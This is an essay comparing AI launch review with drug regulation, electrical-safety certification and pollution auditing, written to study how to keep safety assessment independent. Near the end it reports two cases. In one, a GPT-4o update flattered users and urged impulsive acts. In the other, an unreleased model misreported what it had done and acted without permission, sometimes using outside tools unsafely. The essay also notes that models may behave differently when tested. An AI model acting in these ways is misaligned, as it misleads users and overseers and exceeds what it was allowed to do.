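The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The next year, a trial in about 8,000 patients found that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen, but that patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial's monitoring committee had noticed the heart problems and let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair had owned Merck shares.

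The FDA could not order Merck to change Vioxx's label. It had to negotiate, and information about the heart attacks was not added until April 2002. In September 2004 another trial, in about 2,600 people, found nearly twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug, which some 20 million Americans had taken.

That November, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused serious heart trouble in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans. He said the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, also decided whether to restrict it once it was on sale, while the Office of Drug Safety could only advise. Graham called this "an inherent conflict of interest", because the people who had approved a drug would be slow to accept that anything was wrong with it. He also said that senior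 officials had pressed him to soften the conclusions of his own Vioxx study.

Graham added that the approving office presumed a marketed drug safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to agreeing that a pistol with 100 chambers was loaded only if at least 95 of them held bullets. The comparison is statistically loose, since a result that passes the usual 95% test does not mean that there is a 95% chance of harm. But he was right that approval moves the burden of proof from the company, which had to show that its drug was good enough, to the doubters, who have to show that it isn't. The standard for acting on the evidence against Vioxx therefore became harder to meet just as that evidence was getting stronger.

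The FDA disputed Graham's figures and his account of the agency. Still, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reached a related conclusion in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). It recommended putting a member of the safety office on every review team and having the safety office and the approving office share authority over safety decisions after approval. It wanted safety staff to have real power in the joint judgement, and did not ask for a separate safety agency.

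Congress changed the FDA's powers more than its structure. A 2007 law lets the agency require new studies after approval, order changes to a label's safety warnings and impose conditions on a drug's use, such as special training for doctors. It also required the agency to build a system for finding side effects in medical records. The law addressed the long negotiation over the Vioxx label, but not Graham's complaint that officials were reviewing their own decisions.

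The European Union went further towards a separate finding on safety. Since 2012, its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has assessed the safety of medicines, while another committee recommends whether to approve new drugs. PRAC states its conclusion first, and the body that acts on that conclusion must give scientific reasons if it disagrees. PRAC cannot take a drug off the market, and it considers a drug's benefits as well as its risks.

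Hydroxyethyl starch, a drip for patients who have lost blood, can damage the kidneys and increase deaths in critically ill patients. In 2018 PRAC recommended suspending it, but a group representing national regulators kept it on the market with tighter restrictions and compulsory training. A later study found that doctors were still giving it to patients who should not have had it. PRAC recommended suspension again in 2022, and this time the European Commission ordered it. PRAC's separate finding in 2018 put the objection on the public record and raised the testable question of whether the restrictions would work, but it did not prevent four more years of sales.

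### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA is independent of drug companies, but they pay for much of its work. Under a 1992 law, the agency collects fees from them and in return promises to decide most applications by a deadline, now ten months for standard drugs and six for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got useful drugs sooner, but the deadlines, like fixed launch dates, could lead to rushed approvals.

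In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The first figures were 14% for the near-deadline drugs and 3% for the others.

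The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, said the agency's records had also missed many, and published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a dispute over a handful of records matters a good deal. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a much smaller gap.

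The FDA also objected to the explanation. Janet Woodcock, then a senior official, said the deadlines were guidelines that managers could miss. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argued that the research ignored obvious differences between the drugs. Using cleaner data and controlling for such differences, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so this is partly the agency defending itself, but the objection is reasonable. A drug with excellent results may pass quickly while a more difficult one takes until the deadline, and the difficult one would be riskier even if nobody rushed its review.

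They were responding to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a longer study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), which found that once deadlines existed, approvals piled up just before them. Evidence from advisory committees led Carpenter and his colleagues to suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials should be working out the warnings and how to manage the risks.

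Cohen and colleagues studied deadlines that regulators set for themselves. Across several countries, approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In the United States, December accounted for about 15% of approvals, compared with an average of under 8% for the other months. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, and the researchers found no sign that these drugs were harder cases. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA replied that almost 40% of approvals came in December before the 1992 law and that approvals had since become more evenly spread. The US data start in 1980, so the years before the law may account for part of the December surge.

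The evidence for the bunching of approvals is stronger than the evidence for harm to patients. Even if patients were harmed, that would not prove that the deadlines were a mistake. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many lives the same drugs saved. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurrying them could do more good than harm.

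Carpenter and his co-authors wanted to speed up drug review by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding back some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review. Either approach would suit an AI developer that cannot move its launch dates, provided someone has the power to act on the second review.

### Aducanumab

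A regulator can also become too close to a company whose drug it is reviewing. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both main trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial. The other trial showed no benefit.

FDA staff and Biogen worked together to interpret the conflicting results and wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee that met in November 2020. An FDA statistician disagreed with the favourable reading. Ten of the eleven committee members voted that the positive trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, reasoning that it cleared a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee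 members resigned after the approval.

Two committees of the House of Representatives reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email discussions in one year, and that the agency had failed to keep proper records of many of them. The FDA answered that talking often to companies is part of its job, which is true, and it would have been odd not to explore a confusing result for a disease with so few treatments. But the officials who helped build the argument for the drug then had to judge it, much as Graham's colleagues had to judge their own approvals.

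The better checks came from people who had not worked on the application. The EU's approval committee recommended refusal in December 2021. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. In this case, two other bodies were able to correct the first one's decision because each had its own power to refuse.

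### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a pilot scheme of national priority vouchers, which aimed to shorten drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies could qualify by meeting one of five national priorities. Some priorities, such as treating an unmet medical need, concern patients, but others, such as lowering prices or moving production to the United States, have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe.

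The scheme kept the formal division of duties. According to the FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the ordinary review teams make independent recommendations, a council of senior officials discusses them, and the relevant FDA centre keeps the final decision. The FDA staff manual states that the commissioner chaired the council and moderated its discussions about which drugs should get vouchers and about problems in the reviews, but did not vote on whether a drug was approvable. Even without a vote, a chair who has already named a drug a national priority can easily make his hopes for it known.

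Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that the FDA's scheme to speed up drug reviews might be illegal and that reviewers had heard they could skip important steps, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports that two senior members of Congress feared the scheme could be used to favour the president's allies and called its timetable "absurdly short". RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, said it was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

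The reviewers resisted some of the pressure to decide quickly. Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had delayed one decision by two weeks because of doubtful trial data and a risk of abuse. They delayed another, on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, by more than a month after reports of harm that included a death. They could do this because the target date was not binding. The FDA said throughout that voucher drugs had to meet the same legal standards as any others.

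In *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, McGovern (2026) counts 22 drugs with vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule. No company has received a new voucher since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the program and that career scientists were again overseeing the timing of the remaining reviews. The health department says the pilot continues. It is too early to know whether the fast approvals let through more dangerous drugs, and 12 drugs may be too few to ever tell.

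The FDA also had more than 1,000 vacancies in November after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and the latest attempt to appoint a commissioner has collapsed (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). It appears to have paused publishing the letters telling companies why it turned down a drug (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). An independent judge still needs enough people to read the evidence, and outsiders need to see its reasons to notice when its standards slip.

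### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, which suits medicines because both mostly fall on the same person. With severe AI hazards, most of the victims would be outsiders. Weighing benefits against harms could still make sense for society as a whole, but a favorable result could no longer substitute for anyone's consent.

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem with opioids. A pain pill can help the patient who takes it as directed and kill a teenager who finds it in the bathroom cabinet. In 2017 the US National Academies told the FDA to consider such harms to other people, as well as the effects on patients, when deciding on opioids. Even in medicine, the usual benefit-risk judgement had to change when much of the harm fell on people other than the patient.

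The FDA also does not sell the drugs it evaluates, and this independence makes it tolerable for one body to judge both benefits and risks. A developer that weighs the benefits of its own model against the risks, as Anthropic does in its risk-benefit determination, lacks that independence.

Drug regulators and AI assessors also work from different evidence. The trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal compared about 1,300 people taking the drug with about 1,300 who were not, and counted heart attacks and strokes in each group. No trial can count the engineered epidemics that follow from releasing a model, so an AI assessor has to reason from what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A benefit-risk calculation that weighs a guess about risk against plentiful figures on a product's commercial benefits will tend to favour the benefits.

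The comparison with drug regulation fits everyday safety much better. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash may be helped by a useful answer or harmed by a wrong one, so a reviewer can sensibly weigh the benefit and the risk together. A rule based only on harm would keep a helpful medical chatbot off the market because of its first serious mistake.

For severe hazards, the clinical hold is a more useful precedent than the approval decision. The FDA can impose a hold long before there is anything to sell, mainly because of the danger, and missing information is enough to justify it. The FDA can also lift the hold when the company supplies that information, so it need not be permanent. But a hold protects trial volunteers, whom the company can identify and contact, while an AI version would have to protect strangers from a model that had not yet been released.

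## How electrical safety certification stays apart from marketing

A laboratory that certifies toasters checks each model against a published list of safety requirements. A toaster that fails one of them cannot carry the laboratory's mark, however well it would sell. The laboratory never considers how well the toaster makes toast, whereas the FDA considers whether a drug does enough good to justify its harm.

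In the United States most of these laboratories are private organisations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, recognises the ones that meet its criteria, and many of its rules require employers to use equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified. These rules cover electrical products and 36 other types. Because they apply to employers, they cover a toaster in an office kitchen but not an identical one at home. Makers usually certify household appliances too because big retailers expect it.

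### One toaster, from sample to mark

The maker chooses a laboratory and sends it a sample. The laboratory draws up a test plan from the standard for that kind of product, which for a toaster is UL 1026, the US standard for household cooking appliances. OSHA does not write these standards. Under its rule, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR), they normally come from standards bodies that consider the views of industry, users, consumers and government.

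Some of the tests concern electric shock. In one, no more than 0.5 milliamps may leak from a portable appliance to someone touching it, which most people would barely feel. In another, engineers apply about 1,000 volts between the live parts and the metal casing for a minute, and the insulation must not break down.

Engineers also test for fire risk. They typically drape cheesecloth over the appliance, simulate a fault such as a jammed switch, and fail the appliance if the cloth ignites. They also test the plastics. To earn V-0, a common flammability grade, a strip of plastic must stop burning within 10 seconds each time the tester removes the flame.

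If the toaster fails, the laboratory reports the problem and the maker fixes it. Once the toaster passes, the laboratory writes a technical report and reviews it before issuing the mark, according to Interference Technology's *nrtl program*. The toaster then appears in a public directory of certified products, which is why people call it "listed". *Revisions to Policy Impacting Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories Regarding Markings* (Sweatt, 2020) describes OSHA's 2019 requirement that the test standard or a similar marking appear with the mark. A buyer can then look up what the laboratory tested.

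Certification work continues after a product goes on sale. Intertek, one of the big laboratories, tells manufacturers in a 2019 letter to customers, *Production Line Testing Certification Requirements*, that they must run regular tests on their own production lines. OSHA's current directive for laboratories took effect in 2019. A 2016 draft of it, *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*, calls for unannounced factory inspections at least twice a year, or at least four times a year if the product is for hazardous locations or the laboratory suspects a problem. The manufacturer must also promise not to sell a changed version until the laboratory accepts the change.

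The draft forbids the laboratory from redesigning a product that fails. An engineer who designed the repair would later have to judge it. FDA officials were in a similar position when they helped Biogen build its case for aducanumab and then had to rule on the drug.

### Why good toast cannot buy a pass

Suppose a standard contains n tests. Call the toaster's results x₁, x₂ and so on, and the limits L₁, L₂ and so on. The toaster passes only if

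x₁ ≤ L₁ and x₂ ≤ L₂ and … and xₙ ≤ Lₙ

The formula does not include price, sales forecasts or the quality of the toast. A toaster that leaks 0.6 milliamps fails, even if it easily meets every other limit and is otherwise excellent. A launch committee that averaged quality and safety would have approved it.

Requiring a product to pass every test is harsh when the tests are unreliable. If a standard had 20 independent tests and each wrongly failed a safe toaster 1% of the time, 18% of safe toasters would fail at least one. Appliance makers can accept this rule because a good meter gives nearly the same reading every time, and because a maker whose product fails can fix the fault and submit it again.

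Usefulness affects the outcome when the standard is written, well before a laboratory tests the product. A rule against any surface hot enough to burn a finger would ban toasters, so the people who write the standard have to allow hot wires. Like the FDA, they weigh benefit against risk, but they do it once for all toasters, usually before a particular maker has a launch date to meet. The laboratory then only has to apply the limits.

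This division fails for products whose purpose is safety. A smoke alarm is dangerous if it doesn't detect smoke, so its safety standard has to test performance. Recent versions of the US standard also include a test that ordinary cooking does not set off the alarm, because people take the batteries out of alarms that annoy them. An AI developer's classifiers are more like smoke alarms than toasters, since the company may loosen them if customers find them annoying.

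### Who may own a laboratory

OSHA's rule requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who must use certified equipment. OSHA (1995) explained that a laboratory could still share some of its work with others, even the manufacturer, if it kept the final say over approval and the certification mark.

Until 2019, OSHA's policy was to presume that a laboratory was under improper pressure if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, owned more than 2% of it. OSHA presumed the same if the laboratory received significant financing from a manufacturer or if one of its senior employees had a large financial interest in a manufacturer. The laboratory could rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence".

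OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) shows how this separation worked in a difficult case. Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, became part of the testing group Bureau Veritas in 2005. The investment company Wendel controlled Bureau Veritas and also owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. In 2007 OSHA asked for proof that Wendel's stake in Legrand did not compromise the laboratory's independence.

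Curtis-Straus pointed to its record, its compliance committee and its internal "firewalls", and said there was no reason to expect directors to attempt "a complex international conspiracy". That reply missed the problem. Wendel could influence Curtis-Straus without a conspiracy because, as OSHA noted, a parent company can change a subsidiary's leadership or sell it.

Wendel had sold its whole stake in Legrand by June 2013, but OSHA still found too much pressure on the laboratory. Wendel had meanwhile bought nearly all of a company that makes industrial bakery equipment, and it could buy other manufacturers at any time. OSHA also worried that Wendel might want the laboratory to reject products made by Wendel's competitors.

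In April 2014 OSHA renewed Curtis-Straus's recognition, though it said the laboratory was still not free of commercial pressure. The laboratory had to stop certifying products or parts from Wendel's companies, have no directors in common with them, and hire an outside monitor to check its dealings. It had kept its recognition throughout the almost seven years since OSHA's first letter.

The monitor seems to have made the difference. In 2008 OSHA had refused to renew the recognition of Electro-Test, a laboratory owned by the manufacturer Emerson Electric. Electro-Test had promised not to test Emerson's products, but Emerson made so many products, and bought and sold so many companies, that OSHA saw no way to check whether the laboratory kept that promise. The Curtis-Straus solution still has an obvious weakness, because the laboratory hires and pays its own monitor.

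OSHA has since become more flexible. Jillings (2019), in *Directive Transition Memo*, told laboratories that the revised policy would focus on their ability to identify, eliminate and control risks to their impartiality. The 2% limit was crude, but an outsider could check it against a share register. The newer approach can cover pressures that don't appear in a share register, though it relies more on the laboratory to notice them.

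### Testers and deciders

OSHA's current policy builds on ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products. Under that standard, people who took no part in evaluating a product must review the results and decide whether to certify it. The same person may do both the review and the decision.

An engineer who has spent weeks helping a manufacturer understand why its toaster keeps failing will probably want it to pass, and a colleague who sees only the file has less reason to. Splitting the work between them also forces the tester to write things down. In the 2016 draft, OSHA has staff justify in writing how the product complies with each part of the standard and give a reason for every part they skip.

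But the tester and the decider work for the same company, serving the same client. The rule therefore protects much better against one person's attachment to a project than against the company's wish to keep that client. ISO/IEC 17065 partly addresses this by requiring a mechanism, such as a committee with a balance of outside interests, to oversee the certifier's impartiality. If management ignores the committee's advice, the committee can go to the authorities.

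AI developers could adopt the rule separating testers from deciders without waiting for better tests. Different people within a company would then gather the evidence and make the finding, but all of them would still depend on the company's revenue.

### The customer pays

Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 recognised laboratories and told manufacturers they could choose whichever suited them best. Competition keeps prices down and gets products tested sooner, but it may also reward lenient laboratories.

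Letting makers choose their laboratory can help a dangerous product get certified even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous toaster, and their mistakes are independent. A maker who tried all 19 would have a 32% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.98¹⁹). This is the same problem as repeated testing, with a different laboratory for each attempt. It is less serious in practice, because a toaster that leaks too much current in one laboratory will probably leak too much in the next.

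As a partial remedy, the 2016 draft requires a maker that moves a certified product to a new laboratory to hand over the old laboratory's full report and its factory inspection reports from the past year. This stops the maker from hiding known problems from the new laboratory, but it would not catch a maker whose product failed before certification and who then took a fresh sample elsewhere.

The laboratories themselves pay OSHA for the audits that could lead it to revoke their recognition. This is much less risky than paying an assessor they could replace, because OSHA calculates the fees from its own costs and the laboratories cannot switch to a more lenient auditor.

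UL, the best-known American laboratory, has tried to keep some of its work away from these pressures. Its testing business, UL Solutions, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. Its research institute and its standards body, UL Standards & Engagement, stayed nonprofit, so the people who write UL's standards do not work for a company that has to satisfy investors every quarter. The separation is incomplete because the standards body was the testing company's controlling shareholder and sold the shares in the listing. This gave it a financial interest in the business of testing products against its standards, which might tempt it to require more testing than safety needs.

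A laboratory also has a commercial reason to be strict. If a toaster with its mark catches fire, the laboratory faces bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, and manufacturers have no reason to pay for a mark that retailers no longer trust.

The European Union mostly relies on manufacturers, rather than outside laboratories, to assess electrical safety. Under its Low Voltage Directive, the manufacturer of an ordinary household appliance assesses the product, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. National authorities can demand the file, test products from shops and order dangerous ones off the market. Manufacturers usually follow published standards much like the American ones.

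It is hard to say how much self-declaration reduces safety, if at all. The risk is lower because a competitor, a consumer magazine or an inspector can buy the same model of toaster, repeat the test with the right meter and disprove a false claim about leakage current.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a company loses its influence over its assessor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

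From 1996, Gujarat required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, though auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

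The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 factories under a new system for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

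Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found 59% over the limit. The auditors had also reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

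The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the fall in emissions at 28%.

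Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who needed to win the next contract would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

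In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state. According to J-PAL, factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed. Gujarat evidently decided that a company can pay for its own assessment as long as it can't choose the assessor or negotiate the price.

The Gujarat experiment does not show that American laboratories certify dangerous toasters. Those laboratories have valuable certification marks to protect, an agency audits them, and a toaster that starts a fire may survive with the laboratory's name on it. Someone in Gujarat with a bad cough cannot trace it to one auditor's false pollution reading. Severe AI hazards are more like the pollution than the toaster fire, because the victims might never learn which assessment was wrong.

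Duflo and colleagues also cite research on credit rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose debt they rate. In one study, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. That suggests separating teams within a company can help, although the two teams may have differed in other ways.

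### What a toaster has that a frontier model lacks

Certification schemes for AI exist. Auditors can certify how a company manages its AI work under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, and Anthropic obtained such a certificate in January 2025. AIUC-1, a 2025 scheme for AI agents, combines an audit of a company's controls with tests of the agent. Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of most systems classed as high-risk can assess themselves, much as toaster makers do. None of these is a pass/fail test of whether a frontier model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

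A toaster's certificate stays valid because the factory keeps making the same toaster. Software is easier to certify in one respect, because every copy of a model's weights is identical and nobody needs to inspect a production line. But the safeguards are also part of the product, and Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards after launch without changing the model. A toaster maker would have needed the certifying laboratory's approval before selling toasters with a comparable change.

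Toaster engineers also know what to look for, because they have more than a century of shocks and fires to learn from. Even in their field, a new product can reach the market before a standard covers it. Hoverboards began catching fire in large numbers in late 2015, when no US standard covered the whole device. UL published one in early 2016, and that July American companies recalled about 500,000 boards. The standard-writers learned what to test from the fires, but waiting for an engineered epidemic to learn what to test in AI models would be unacceptable.

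A pass is also easier to interpret for an appliance than for an AI model. The leakage limit is based on knowledge of how current affects the human body, so leakage from a toaster that stays below it is unlikely to give anyone a dangerous shock. No comparable knowledge connects a model's score on a biology test to the chance of an attack. A low score may mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers did not know how to bring out its full abilities. Unlike an appliance, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

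Outsiders can't easily repeat the most important AI tests. Anyone can buy a toaster and measure its leakage current, which makes it tolerable for European manufacturers to declare their own appliances safe. But Anthropic, for good reason, does not sell the helpful-only versions of its models. Randomly assigning assessors would not fully replace outside checks, because even in Gujarat, where pollution auditors were randomly assigned, engineers could catch a dishonest auditor only by measuring the same smoke.

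## Which tests answer which question, and how release dates affect them

Before a launch, an AI developer runs some tests that imitate ordinary customers, to see whether the model is ready to sell, and others that imitate determined criminals, to see how much harm it could help them do. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so reviewers can misjudge it if they use one result to answer both questions. They can also misjudge it if the launch date leaves too little time for the slower tests.

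### Testing for customers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a bad ChatGPT update, describes how the company reviews a new version. Automated question sets cover subjects such as maths and coding, and OpenAI treats the scores as a rough guide to how useful the model will be. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model in sessions they call "vibe checks".

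Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much people use each version, and which answer users prefer when they see two side by side. Cost matters too, and at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI quoted a customer who said the model used up to 20% fewer tokens than its rivals for complex creative work.

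A/B tests can be very precise. If 10,000 users each compare two answers and 52% prefer the new model's, the typical sampling error is half a percentage point, so the company can be confident that users like the new model slightly better.

### Testing for attackers

Hazard testers examine models under conditions that few customers would meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells them to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. They use its most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and let it work through a task in steps. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also consider retraining the model, because attackers could do the same.

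Outside testers do much the same. In one cybersecurity test that OpenAI describes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. It also gave the AI agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

The framework divides hazard tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and can include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can request a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

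OpenAI regards any one round of these tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do, so a high score is much more informative than a low one. Suppose the warning level on a test is 70%. A model that scores 80% has the ability, but if testers get it to only 60%, somebody with better tools might reach 75% next month. OpenAI says it allows for this uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how large the allowance should be in the framework's chapter on measurement.

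### A pass on one and not the other

A company can learn almost nothing about attackers from an A/B test because hardly any take part. If one user in a million wants to build a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Even then, if the model helped, that person would probably give it a thumbs-up, which the company would count in the model's favor.

Passing a hazard test is equally weak evidence of readiness, because a model that can't do anything useful will pass easily. Hazard testers also use a version that rarely refuses, so they can't tell how often the finished product will refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

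A model that gets much better at coding has probably got better at hacking too, so a good readiness result can be a reason to look harder for hazards. OpenAI's framework relies partly on this connection. It covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but someone has to notice the increase first, possibly in an ordinary coding test. Hazard assessors therefore need to see the readiness results even if other people run those tests.

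### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to the post-mortem, OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked good when the company tested it separately.

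The combined update generally did well on automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch review included no test for sycophancy.

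OpenAI released an update with good metrics despite misgivings from a few experts, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

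The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause it. Suppose users approve of 50% of candid answers about their plans and 70% of flattering ones. An update that replaces candour with flattery in a quarter of those conversations raises approval from 50% to 55%, and the product team sees an improvement. Users also give ratings too early to judge some advice. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement can press thumbs-up within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

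OpenAI's hazard tests were not designed to catch a chatbot that was too eager to please well-meaning users either. Its framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Nine days before the rollout, OpenAI had published a version that dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its other safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered answers about suicide and health.

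OpenAI describes its choice as whether to launch or withhold the update, but it could also have waited while someone worked out what was bothering the testers and built a test for it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of the updates that worried them would have a serious fault. Cancelling all of those updates would be wasteful, but a 31% chance of a serious fault is about three times the usual risk, which is enough to justify a week's delay.

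Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It said expert impressions could be enough to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

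The new rule prevents popularity from overriding a warning, which was the main problem in April. But it also brings some faults that concern only readiness into the safety review. That makes sense for everyday safety, as long as arguments over an irritating tone don't take up time needed for weapons tests.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which doesn't give the A/B scores, say how many testers were uneasy or name the person who made the decision. Its admission that it overrode a warning is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. The amount of harm is also unclear. A press article about people and the chatbot answers that "sent them spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), but it is hard to separate the effects of the version in use for a few days in April from those of other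 versions.

### The agent that wouldn't stop and ask

Seventeen months later, deception did help block the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

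Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without getting permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, the day before its developer conference, that it would not release the model.

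Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes her as saying that OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a model runs into difficulty. An agent has to work through some obstacles to be useful, but if it never gives up, it will eventually break into something.

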